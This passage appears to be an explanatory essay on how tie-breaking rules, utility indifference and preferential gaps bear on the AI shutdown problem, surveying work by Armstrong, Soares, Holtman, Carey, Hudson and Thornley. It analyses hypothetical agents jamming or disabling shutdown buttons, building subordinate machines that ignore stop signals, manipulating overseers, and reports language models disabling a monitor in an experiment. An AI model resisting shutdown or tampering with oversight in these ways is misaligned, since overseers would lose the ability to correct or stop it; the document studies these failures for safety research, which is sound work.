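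This argument applies to random draws over outcomes, and a draw over actions can have the opposite effect. Turner and Tadepalli compare a draw over outcomes to driving to a random destination, and a draw over actions to turning the steering wheel at random. They imagine that the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it moves down. A uniform draw over moves then kills the player 80% of the time, although the player lives in most possible futures. A program that breaks ties one action at a time is closer to the random steering wheel, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to stay operational.

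### What the count leaves open about a particular agent

The theorem compares settings, but any given agent has only one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the earlier paper that Turner and Tadepalli generalize. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Because the agent maximizes the values it has, it will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those values would lead it to avoid shutdown.

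Thorstad considers the most natural reply, which is that such an agent is lucky because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. That may be true, but it is a claim about training, and the theorem counts every arrangement equally, however likely training is to produce it.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge some of these gaps. They say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI agents that seek power over the world. They also note that changing an algorithm's reward can retarget it only if the algorithm is capable enough. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the item-collection rewards they consider, so changing those rewards can't make it leave.

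If the reward gave every item the same weight, they expect the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some behaviours more readily than others, to produce agents that stay in the first room. A final screen drawn uniformly at random would almost always be outside that room.

Thorstad's other main objection shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of values favour entering it. Either agents would tend to go there, and designers have an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down and value it accordingly. In the second case, Thorstad argues, the number of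 states was never a good guide to behaviour.

The first answer is correct for an agent that picks at random from a list of outcomes. If shutdown is one of five tied outcomes, the agent shuts down 20% of the time. If the programmer replaces shutdown with sixteen Dreamland states, the agent ends up in one of them 16 times out of 20. A trained model doesn't choose from such a list, so the second answer seems more plausible for it. If that answer is right, the theorem is of little use for predicting what the model will do.

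### When tossing a coin makes the agent worse off

An agent that maximizes expected utility loses nothing by randomizing between tied options, because a coin toss between two options each worth 2.5 is also worth 2.5. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody, 2023) shows that an agent can lose by randomizing if it instead follows risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak.

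On Buchak's theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one,

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives unlikely improvements less weight.

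In Doody's example, a racehorse called Easy Street has a one-in-four chance of winning. A bet on the horse pays 4 if it wins and 2 if it loses. A bet against it pays 3 if it loses and 1 if it wins. For the cautious agent, the first bet is worth 2 + (1/4)² × 2 and the second is worth 1 + (3/4)² × 2. The bets tie because both are worth 2.125.

If the agent tosses a coin to decide between them, it faces a gamble with four possible payoffs. It gets at least 1 for certain, at least 2 with probability 7/8, at least 3 with probability 1/2, and 4 with probability 1/8. The value of the toss is

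1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = 2.03125.

The agent would therefore do better by its own standards to take either bet outright. Doody finds this preference hard to justify as caution, because the toss has the same average payoff and variance (a common measure of risk) as each bet.

The loss can also affect earlier decisions. Suppose one door lets the agent choose either of the two bets or a sure payment of 2.125, while another door has only a payment of 2.0625. Every prize behind the first door is better than the one behind the second. But if the agent expects to pick among the first door's three prizes at random, that door is worth only 2, so the agent chooses the second.

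The agent can avoid this by considering the prizes one at a time and either taking the prize or discarding it and tossing a coin between the other two. Each prize is worth 2.125, which is more than a coin toss between the other two, so the agent takes whichever prize it considers first. This has the same effect as taking the first option in a list, but here the rule follows from the agent's attitude to risk.

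Doody presents these results as an objection to Buchak's theory. A defender could answer that the agent should settle on a plan in advance and stick to it. Doody replies, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, that this would make the theory's advice almost the same as expected utility theory's. The objection doesn't apply to agents that maximize expected utility, including those that are cautious only because each extra unit of money is worth less to them. But the results do show that an agent can be indifferent between two options and still care how it chooses between them.

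### Does a tie-breaking rule amount to a value?

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer who sees only an agent's choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, which corresponds to a preferential gap. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain how. If a person is indifferent between two options, both should compare in the same way with any third option. Suppose someone picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. If this person were indifferent between x and y, they would also always pick x over z. They are therefore probably indecisive about x.

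The method relies on an assumption about how orderly the person's preferences are. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) finds that this assumption places no extra restriction on choices, so choices alone can't confirm it.

Indifference is harder to tell from strict preference when choices are partly random. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider someone who picks x over y 99% of the time. A tie-breaking rule that heavily favours x could explain this, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and sometimes makes a mistake or has a change of mood. That inference is reasonable for people but can be wrong for programs. The courier agent with a weighted draw usually hires the backup, although it rates the closure just as highly and makes no mistakes.

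Economists can get better evidence by letting people select several options at once, as in the experiment reported by Gerasimou (2021) in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. Similarly, an engineer can have a program print the whole optimal set. But an engineer who knows that two plans tied might still wonder whether the rule that chose between them is one of the agent's values.

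Values normally concern what happens in the world, so one test is to change a plan's description, keep its effects the same, and see whether the choice changes. If the programmer renames "close the road" as "shut the road", the alphabetical rule switches to hiring the backup. Changing the order of an addition can reverse a choice that depended on rounding. Renaming a plan doesn't affect a uniform draw, but listing it as two separate plans makes it more likely to be chosen. A weighted draw depends on how often people use a plan, which is a fact about the world but not about the plan's effects. A default rule depends on the type of action. Of the common rules, only a secondary criterion such as cost consistently depends on outcomes.

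A value should also persist across situations. An agent that breaks ties by cost will economize in any city and on any errand, whatever its plans are called. The alphabetical agent would stop favouring closures if the programmer had written the list in another language.

The last test is sweetening, which means slightly improving one of the tied options. Under every rule, the agent then picks the improved option, because the tie is gone. The courier agent that breaks ties by cost would hire a slightly more reliable backup even if the fee were a thousand times the price of a barrier. Pac-Man's tendency to survive under a uniform draw is just as easily reversed. If death were worth slightly more than either fruit, he would go straight to the ghost, so the tendency isn't a desire for self-preservation.

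One can argue from this that no tie-breaking rule is a value, because the agent would give up nothing for what the rule favours. Chang's idea that people can create reasons supports the same conclusion. In an example from Swanepoel and Corks, a manager with two equally qualified applicants makes membership of a debate club a reason to hire one of them. A program that takes the applicant with the lower number doesn't create a reason in this way. An agent that maximizes expected utility would also have no reason to protect its tie-breaking rule, because it would expect to lose nothing if a programmer replaced the rule, although one of Doody's cautious agents might expect a loss.

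On the other hand, an agent that puts utility first and cost second makes the same choices as one that uses cost only to break ties. If values are just patterns of choice, there are no grounds for calling only the first agent's concern for cost a value. Once the parcel has arrived, both agents also choose everything they do on the basis of cost.

There is a fairly good case for calling a secondary criterion a value, although any other consideration in the agent's utility function outweighs it. The case is weak for list order, rounding and uniform draws, which make the agent act as if it had preferences, but only until somebody rewrites the list or changes the code. Weighted draws and default actions fall in between. A weighted draw may reproduce the effects of human values, for example by rarely closing roads, but only because the people it copies had those values.

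## If an agent is indifferent to being shut down, what decides whether the button works?

Utility indifference is a design that creates a tie on purpose. It adjusts an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not some event, usually its own shutdown, occurs.

Utility indifference responds to a worry that an agent with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to prevent a press. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. Thorstad thinks such arguments need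 substantial further assumptions before they show that agents would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two prospects, which is the kind of agent utility indifference aims to produce.

### Armstrong's explosives

Armstrong (2010) made the first technical proposal in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines an AI whose makers don't fully understand its goals and have surrounded it with explosives. A person with a finger on the detonator watches for any sign that the AI is about to turn against humanity. Before turning, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong expects this to be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI.

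The remedy is to make the AI value an explosion exactly as much as the success of its plan. The makers don't know how much the AI values the plan, so they can't set the number by hand. Armstrong instead derives it from the AI's own utility function, u.

Let X be a chance event with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and does nothing if the result is 0. For each possible history of the world up to the measurement, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds in which the result is 1, and U₀ the average where it is 0. The new utility function, v, is the same as u except in worlds where the result is 1. In those worlds,

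v = u − U₁ + U₀.

If u averages 5 after an explosion and 80 without one, the construction adds 75 to every world with an explosion. Both averages are then 80, so the AI expects 80 however likely an explosion is. Armstrong concludes that before the measurement, the AI will make the same decisions whatever the probability of each result. The proof shows only that the AI will rank its options the same way, so a tie-breaking rule could still make its decisions depend on the probability.

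The construction doesn't by itself keep the AI away from the explosives. Armstrong expects the AI to leave them alone because that plan is simpler and so less likely to fail. If seizing the detonator lowered the plan's chance of success from 99% to 98%, the AI would strictly prefer to leave it alone. But if the AI could disable the detonator without any risk, perhaps as a side effect of something it was going to do anyway, both plans would have the same value, and nothing in u or v would favour the simpler one. A preference for simple plans would have to come from a secondary criterion, which Armstrong's construction doesn't include.

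### The three-step model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied Armstrong's idea to an agent with a shutdown button. The researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they treat shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. They want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, but not to try to cause or prevent the press. Any machines or successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

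In their model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a₂. The programmers write two utility functions, U_N for normal operation and U_S for shutdown. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But if shutdown yields too little utility, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press. If it yields too much, the agent will do the same to cause one, for example by doing harm to scare the programmers into pressing the button.

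Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction term, f, to the utility of shutdown:

U = U_N if there is no press

U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The term f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. After a press, the agent's second action can't change f, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down. The button therefore works, as long as it still exists and somebody can press it.

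Whether it still exists depends on the first action. To find the expected utility of a₁ after a press, we add E[U_S | press; a₁] to f(a₁). The shutdown terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | no press; a₁]. This is also what the agent expects if there is no press. So, however likely a press is,

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

It follows directly, as Theorem 4 of the paper states, that the agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher normal utility given that nobody presses the button. It behaves as if it pursued the normal goal and believed nobody would press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and list it among the aims of indifference methods.

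Soares and colleagues stress that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the probability that the button is pressed. But the same equation also implies that two actions tie whenever they have equal normal utility given that the button isn't pressed, whatever they do to the button.

Suppose the courier agent's employer installs a button that recalls the agent. The agent has decided to hire the backup courier, which gives it a 0.99 chance of delivering on time if nobody recalls it. It can also do something to the button as it leaves.

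| First action | Normal utility if there is no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the backup, leave the button alone | 0.99 | 20% | 0.99 |
| Hire the backup, jam the button | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Hire the backup, provoke the employer | 0.99 | 90% | 0.99 |

If jamming the button took long enough to lower the chance of a timely delivery to 0.989, the agent would strictly prefer not to jam it. If jamming didn't lower that chance, the tie-breaking rule would decide. Under the alphabetical rule, "jam" comes before "leave" and "provoke", so the agent would jam the button every time.

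### Machines that don't have to stop

The agent's effect on other machines can matter more than its effect on the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent can include a feature that safely stops the machines after someone presses the button, or leave it out. U_S may penalize machines that keep running, but the correction cancels the penalty.

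Suppose the project's normal utility is 100 with the stop feature and 100.001 without it, because leaving it out saves the agent a little programming time. Under U_S, a button press is worth 0 if the machines stop and −1,000,000 if they don't.

| Software | Normal utility | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stop feature | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
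| Without the stop feature | 100.001 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100.001 | 100.001 |

The agent strictly prefers to leave the feature out, and by Theorem 6 it would do so however small the saving and however large the penalty. If the feature costs nothing, both rows come to 100, and the tie-breaking rule decides whether the machines obey the stop command. A programmer who happened to list the software with the stop feature first would get safe machines, but with even the slightest cost the agent would leave the feature out again.

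The minus sign in the correction causes this. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online AI alignment reference, warns against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function. Anything that makes pressing the button more disastrous also increases the agent's compensation for it, so the agent behaves as if U_S did not exist. The article credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

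The effect also follows from what Soares and colleagues asked for. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal agent until the button is pressed can't put any resources into preparing for the press. They leave open how much time and effort it should put into preparing. They think telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what would also be a mistake, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

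### A failure that no tie-breaking rule would fix

The same correction has another problem, which doesn't involve a tie. Suppose the agent is about to see the result of a coin toss, which is worth 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching has an expected utility of 5, the average of 10 and 0. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent the same utility as if it had won. Soares and colleagues call this an incentive to "manage the news".

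The agent prefers building the arm to watching by 5, so it would still build the arm if the materials reduced its payoff by 4. A bonus for watching would change its choice only if the bonus were more than 5. Because the agent has a strict preference, a new tie-breaking rule would make no difference. If heads and tails were both worth 10, the arm would bring no advantage and the two actions would tie again.

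The preference can also lead the agent to interfere with people. If the programmers were likely to shut the agent down after an event the agent considered very good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment so that somebody would press it.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a correction that removes much of this incentive and tested it in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns it 2 before a button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people discuss the drawbacks of petrol cars and press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also spend a step lobbying them to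 make the press come earlier or later, but it then builds only nine petrol cars in that step.

Without a correction, the agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button whenever it has any lobbying power. Holtman tried to stop this by changing the reward for electric cars after the button is pressed. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still lobbied for a later press, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the values Holtman tried, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying.

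A correction term removes the need to find this balance by hand. When the button is pressed, Holtman's version gives the agent a reward equal to the difference between what it could get from then on under the normal goal and under the shutdown goal. At all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison, the agent with the correction built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the button press and switched to electric cars.

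This good behaviour depends on the tenth car, which the agent would lose by lobbying. Because the correction cancels anything it could gain in return, the agent strictly prefers not to lobby. If lobbying didn't reduce the number of cars made, it would tie with ordinary production. The formula that defines the agent uses an operator called "pickargmax", which selects one of the best actions. Holtman doesn't define which one it selects when there are several.

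Holtman's simulator makes ties visible by tracing every course of action that the agent considers optimal. In one experiment, the agent can also press the button itself at step 3, or disable it permanently. If the agent does either, the factory's car production during that step is a multiple of the normal amount, and Holtman varies that multiple.

| Output factor | Courses of action the agent considers optimal |
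|---|---|
| 0.99 | Leave the button alone |
| 1.00 | Leave the button alone, press it, or disable it |
| 1.01 | Press the button or disable it |

With ten cars per step, the difference between adjacent rows is a tenth of a car. Losing that much is enough to stop the agent from tampering with the button, and gaining that much is enough to make it tamper. In the last row, the agent strictly prefers tampering but is still indifferent between two ways of doing it, which have opposite outcomes for the people in the simulation. Pressing the button switches the factory to electric cars three steps early, while disabling it keeps the factory building petrol cars after everyone has decided that it should stop.

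An agent that broke these ties uniformly would disable the button one time in three at a factor of 1.00, and half the time at 1.01. If both kinds of tampering carried no penalty at each of the six steps before the press, the agent would leave the button alone throughout with a probability of only (1/3)^6, or 1 in 729, and would end up disabling it in almost half of all runs.

Holtman also simulated a gamble like the one with the coin. At step 3 the agent can build an arm at no cost and make a bet that yields twenty cars if it wins and none if it loses. If it loses, the arm presses the button. An agent with a correction modelled on that of Soares and colleagues took the bet at all the odds Holtman tried, even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's own agent ignores the arm and considers only the expected number of cars. It refuses the bet at 40%, takes it at 60%, and is indifferent at 50%,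 where the bet and ordinary production both yield ten cars on average. This agent therefore no longer builds the arm to manage the news, but the arm doesn't deter it from taking a fair bet either.

### Successors and subordinate machines

An agent that can rewrite itself could also remove its shutdown behaviour. Armstrong thought it likely, though not guaranteed, that an indifferent AI would replace its utility function only with another indifferent one. Arbital's article concludes that a self-modifying AI would not keep its shutdown function. Holtman argues that this pessimism comes partly from models that put the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it.

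In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent strictly prefers to protect it if there is any chance that the button will be pressed. Suppose a properly functioning shutdown agent could earn 10 after a press, while a successor with a corrupted shutdown goal would earn only 4 by the original standard. Holtman bases the correction on what a proper shutdown agent could earn, so it subtracts 10 in both cases, and the agent ends up with 6 less if the goal is corrupted.

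The agent is still indifferent to changes that leave its behaviour the same. In one experiment, it can spend step 3 rewriting its reward for electric cars while building the usual number of petrol cars. If the new reward is 0.5 or 1.5, the successor will keep building petrol cars until the button is pressed, since each still earns 2, so the original agent is indifferent to making the change. If the new reward is 2.5, the successor would switch to electric cars, so the original agent strictly prefers not to make the change.

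At exactly 2.0, petrol and electric cars tie for the successor, so the original agent's choice depends on how the successor will break ties. Holtman programmed the simulator with the pessimistic assumption that the successor will take whichever tied action is worst by the original standard. The agent therefore rejects the change. If it knew that the successor would choose petrol cars, it would expect to lose nothing and would be indifferent again. The simulated agent's caution at 2.0 thus comes from the pessimistic assumption, and an agent that used "pickargmax" alone might not be cautious there.

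These ties also caused a problem for Holtman's proof that the agent is corrigible. To keep the reward function from gradually drifting, Holtman added a tie-breaking rule. If any of the best actions leaves the reward function unchanged, the agent must take one of those. The proof also requires the agent to pick among them in a fixed way. Holtman's example is to take the shortest command, and the first in alphanumeric order if several are equally short.

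That rule protects the reward function but not the button, because an agent can disable the button without changing its own rewards. In the experiment with the output factor, Holtman labels ordinary production "p", pressing the button "P" and disabling it "D". If these labels were the actual commands, all three would be equally short and "D" would come first, so at a factor of 1.00 the agent would disable the button.

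The problem of the construction project recurs when the agent can build subordinate machines. Holtman lets the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subordinate agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both versions cost the same, and the corrected agent is indifferent between them. If a line that ignores the signal lowers what even a proper shutdown agent could earn from 10 to −20, the correction subtracts −20 instead of 10, so the corrected agent loses nothing.

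To solve this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 during normal operation whenever a shutdown agent in the same situation would be able to earn less than a set minimum. This turns the tie into a strict preference for the line that obeys. It also makes the agent willing to sacrifice some production in advance for the sake of shutdown. In another simulation, the factory will lose its ability to build electric cars unless the agent gives up one petrol car. The agent gives up the car only when the penalty is in place, and without it the factory eventually stands idle.

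The penalty covers only what the shutdown goal measures. In the factory, that goal counts finished cars, so a line that makes only petrol engines could ignore the stop signal without triggering the penalty. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subordinates anyway, because an agent that is uncertain about its future needs may want to redirect them. This reason is plausible for many projects but weak for an agent that plans as though its goal will never change.

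Holtman also found a strict incentive that resembles managing the news. If a device could detect which reward function the agent was using, the agent would build one that sabotaged electric car production only when it detected the pure shutdown function. The device would never go off, because the real agent uses the combined function. But it would lower the hypothetical shutdown reward that the correction subtracts, which would increase the agent's actual reward. Holtman's revised correction removes this incentive by calculating the hypothetical reward as though the agent still used the combined function.

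### Rounding errors

Exact indifference is also difficult to maintain in a computer. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs. Holtman reduced these errors in the second version. Rounding could also disturb the indifference itself, because the correction adds and subtracts the same quantity and the two must cancel.

Suppose an agent expects a normal utility of 0.1 and a shutdown utility of −1,000. The correction is then 1,000.1, and the total after a press should be 0.1. In standard double-precision arithmetic, −1,000 + 1,000.1 comes to 0.10000000000002274, which is slightly more than 0.1, so the agent would strictly prefer a press. If the shutdown utility were −1,000,000, the same calculation would give 0.09999999997671694, and the agent would strictly prefer to prevent a press.

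A programmer can avoid this error by cancelling the terms on paper and having the program rank first actions by their normal utility given that the button isn't pressed. But this only restores the exact tie, so the tie-breaking rule decides again.

### Can designers make tampering costly?

Holtman proposes breaking the three-way tie by keeping the output factor below 1. If the agent needs substantial physical resources to press or disable the button, it will prefer to use them to build cars. Holtman thinks designers can usually arrange this without much difficulty.

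In one suggested design, the button is a stream of messages. An operations centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue with its normal goal, and if the messages stop, a process inside the agent responds as if the button had been pressed. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signatures by breaking the encryption or stealing the centre's key, either of which would take a lot of resources. The designers could also penalize the agent whenever an object enters a safety zone around its computer and receiver, though Holtman accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

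These measures would break the tie in the right direction as long as the agent gained no more from tampering than it lost. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that designers can count on this. Carey considers an agent that learns what a person wants from the person's instructions, and supposes that a programming mistake gives it the wrong reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases the agent causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value of using it by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so without a reliable shutdown button the person is better off not using the agent.

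Carey gives the agent a shutdown button that it must obey, but also lets it take a route that avoids the button. Under a simple version of utility indifference, shutting down gives the agent as much utility as it would expect at the point where the button becomes available. If avoiding that point leaves the agent slightly worse off, the agent goes there and obeys, and the person's expected value is 0.9. If avoiding it leaves the agent slightly better off, the faulty agent stays away, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected value. Carey considers the second case just as realistic as the first, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

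Holtman's and Carey's results agree about what an indifferent agent does when interfering with the button brings a net gain and when it brings a net loss. They differ about which would be true of a real button. A designer can make a signature hard to forge, but can't list everything a very capable agent might gain from the button's hardware or from the time of the people who guard it. Holtman's argument is therefore stronger for agents whose options the designers understand well, while Carey's doubt is hard to dismiss for an agent that could find uses nobody had thought of. If the agent instead had a preferential gap between two options, it would by definition still have no preference after a small enough benefit was added to one of them, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option.

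One might try to keep the agent always exactly indifferent by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by avoiding shutdown. Carey replies that the agent's choice would then often be undefined. One tie-breaking rule, considered in a footnote, is to do what the human says. But the agent would be indifferent whenever it could shut down or its actions could change the chance of a shutdown. It would have to ask for instructions each time, which Carey thinks would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. This is an objection to the rule's usefulness rather than its safety. The rule might be acceptable for an agent that seldom faces such choices, or whose owner doesn't mind frequent questions.

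### When indifference is enough

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) works out conditions under which utility indifference would keep a person in control. It divides control into three requirements. The agent must be obedient, meaning it shuts down when the person asks. The person must be vigilant, meaning they ask whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them than shutting it down. And the agent must be cautious, meaning shutting it down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. This last requirement rules out agents that protect themselves by becoming indispensable.

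As in the three-step model, the agent acts once before the instruction and once after it. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, meets a slightly weakened version of the three requirements if four conditions hold:

1. Every first-stage policy that is optimal for the normal goal, given no request to shut down, leaves the person vigilant.
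2. After every such policy, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person will ask for shutdown and some chance that they won't.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves the person no worse off than the baseline.

Conditions 1 and 2 require every tied policy to be safe, so the theorem holds for any tie-breaking rule. In Holtman's experiment at an output factor of 1.00, the conditions fail because disabling the button is one of the optimal first actions, even though the agent might leave the button alone.

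Under Condition 4, shutdown is harmless whatever the agent has done, so the agent never has to give up any normal utility to keep it harmless. That may be true of a chatbot, but it is hardly true of an agent that runs a power grid or operates heavy machinery. If keeping shutdown harmless does require giving up some normal utility, the agent won't do it, because it plans as though nobody will ask it to shut down.

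Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, a revised design by Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises the sum of the normal utility it would earn if somebody set the instruction to "continue" and the shutdown utility it would earn if somebody set it to "shut down". It can't increase either one by influencing which instruction the person gives. But shutdown utility now counts in its planning, so it strictly prefers construction machines that stop over equally cheap machines that don't, and will pay something for the feature. The second condition also becomes much weaker, because some obedient policy still has to exist but the agent no longer needs to be able to obey after every optimal first action.

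Under causal indifference, talking the person out of a shutdown ties with leaving them alone if it has no other effect on the agent's goals. If it has a side benefit, the agent strictly prefers to talk them out of it. Carey and Everitt describe a case in which manipulation earns the agent a bonus and sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, who ends up with an expected utility of −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given them 0.

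A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), includes a deliberate tie-breaker. It lets the agent refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent a change in another way. The design then scores each action as though the agent had refused, whether or not it did, which makes the agent indifferent between refusing and accepting. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie. In an experiment with three language models, prompts that described a goal of this kind reduced the rate at which the models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%. The experiment used only prompts, so it doesn't establish how a model trained on such a goal would behave.

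The bonus only determines whether the agent accepts a request that reaches it. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the design doesn't strictly discourage preventing a request from being sent if the agent loses nothing by doing so. Like Holtman, Hudson concludes that designers should ensure the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the channel.

*Corrigibility* ends by suggesting that a solution may have to abandon utility maximization in its usual form. A later proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks the agent's goals in strict order of priority, with several safety goals first and the ordinary task last. One of the safety goals requires the agent to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The agent would therefore leave the button alone even if jamming it made the task much easier. But strict priority also means the agent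 would give up any amount of task performance to avoid the smallest predicted drop in that chance.

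## Is having no preference safer than being indifferent?

An agent that is exactly indifferent to its shutdown button will jam it for the slightest gain, because an indifferent agent strictly prefers whichever option is improved, however slightly. Elliott Thornley has therefore proposed giving agents preferential gaps instead. An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no preference between them, even after a small improvement to either one.

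People seem to have no preference between some options without being indifferent between them. Someone torn between a career in philosophy and one as a trapeze artist would probably still be torn if the university offered another $10 a year.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, defines indifference and preferential gaps in terms of weak preference, where X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. It has a preferential gap between them if neither is true.

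Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts. It runs for either a short or a long time before shutting down, and finds between zero and five facts. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three.

| Options | If the agent is indifferent | If the agent has a preferential gap |
|---|---|---|
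| Short run with 3 facts, long run with 3 | Either | Either |
| Short run with 4 facts, long run with 3 | Short run | Either |
| Short run with 3 facts, long run with 4 | Long run | Either |
| Short run with 4 facts, short run with 3 | 4 facts | 4 facts |

Ok and Tserenjigmid's test rules out indifference in the last column, because the agent prefers one long run to the other but has no preference between either long run and the short run with three facts.

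### Three theorems about the shutdown button

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad discusses the first, which is that an agent with a preference about what happens after the button is pressed will act on that preference. The theorem's main assumption is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. It also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

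The second theorem implies that an agent with transitive preferences and no gaps will have many preferences between short and long runs. The fact-finding agent has six possible short runs and six possible long ones, which makes 36 pairs. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to prevent or cause a press.

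The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the agent is indifferent between earning 6 and then 2, and earning 6 and then shutting down. If it is patient, it might prefer earning 5 and then 5 to earning 6 and then 2. It must then also prefer earning 5 and then 5 to earning 6 and then shutting down, so it would give up 1 now to avoid the shutdown. If it also prefers earning 6 and then 2 to earning 7 and then losing 1, it would give up 1 now to shut down and avoid the loss. An indifferent agent can therefore have reason to give up earnings either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and Thornley shows that more patient agents will give up more.

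Thornley then looks for an assumption that a designer could drop. The first theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that didn't think even one step ahead, but such an agent would be of little use. Utility indifference drops the assumption that a preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Thornley's own proposal drops completeness, the assumption that rules out preferential gaps.

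### Choosing a lifespan at random

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. If the agent can choose exactly how long to run, it should pick a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time.

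In Thornley's usage, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By that standard, a courier agent that breaks ties alphabetically, and so reliably closes the road, prefers closing it.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses its lifespan at random need not resist shutdown at random, because outside training, a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length occurred. Resisting shutdown therefore changes how likely each length is, but every length remains possible whether or not the agent resists.

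To get from POST to an agent that leaves the button alone, Thornley adds a principle called Neutrality. Under this principle, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything it values to make one length more likely. Similarly, if you have no preference between ice cream flavours and a shop spins a wheel to decide the flavour of your free ice cream, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

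In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the start.

| Action | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
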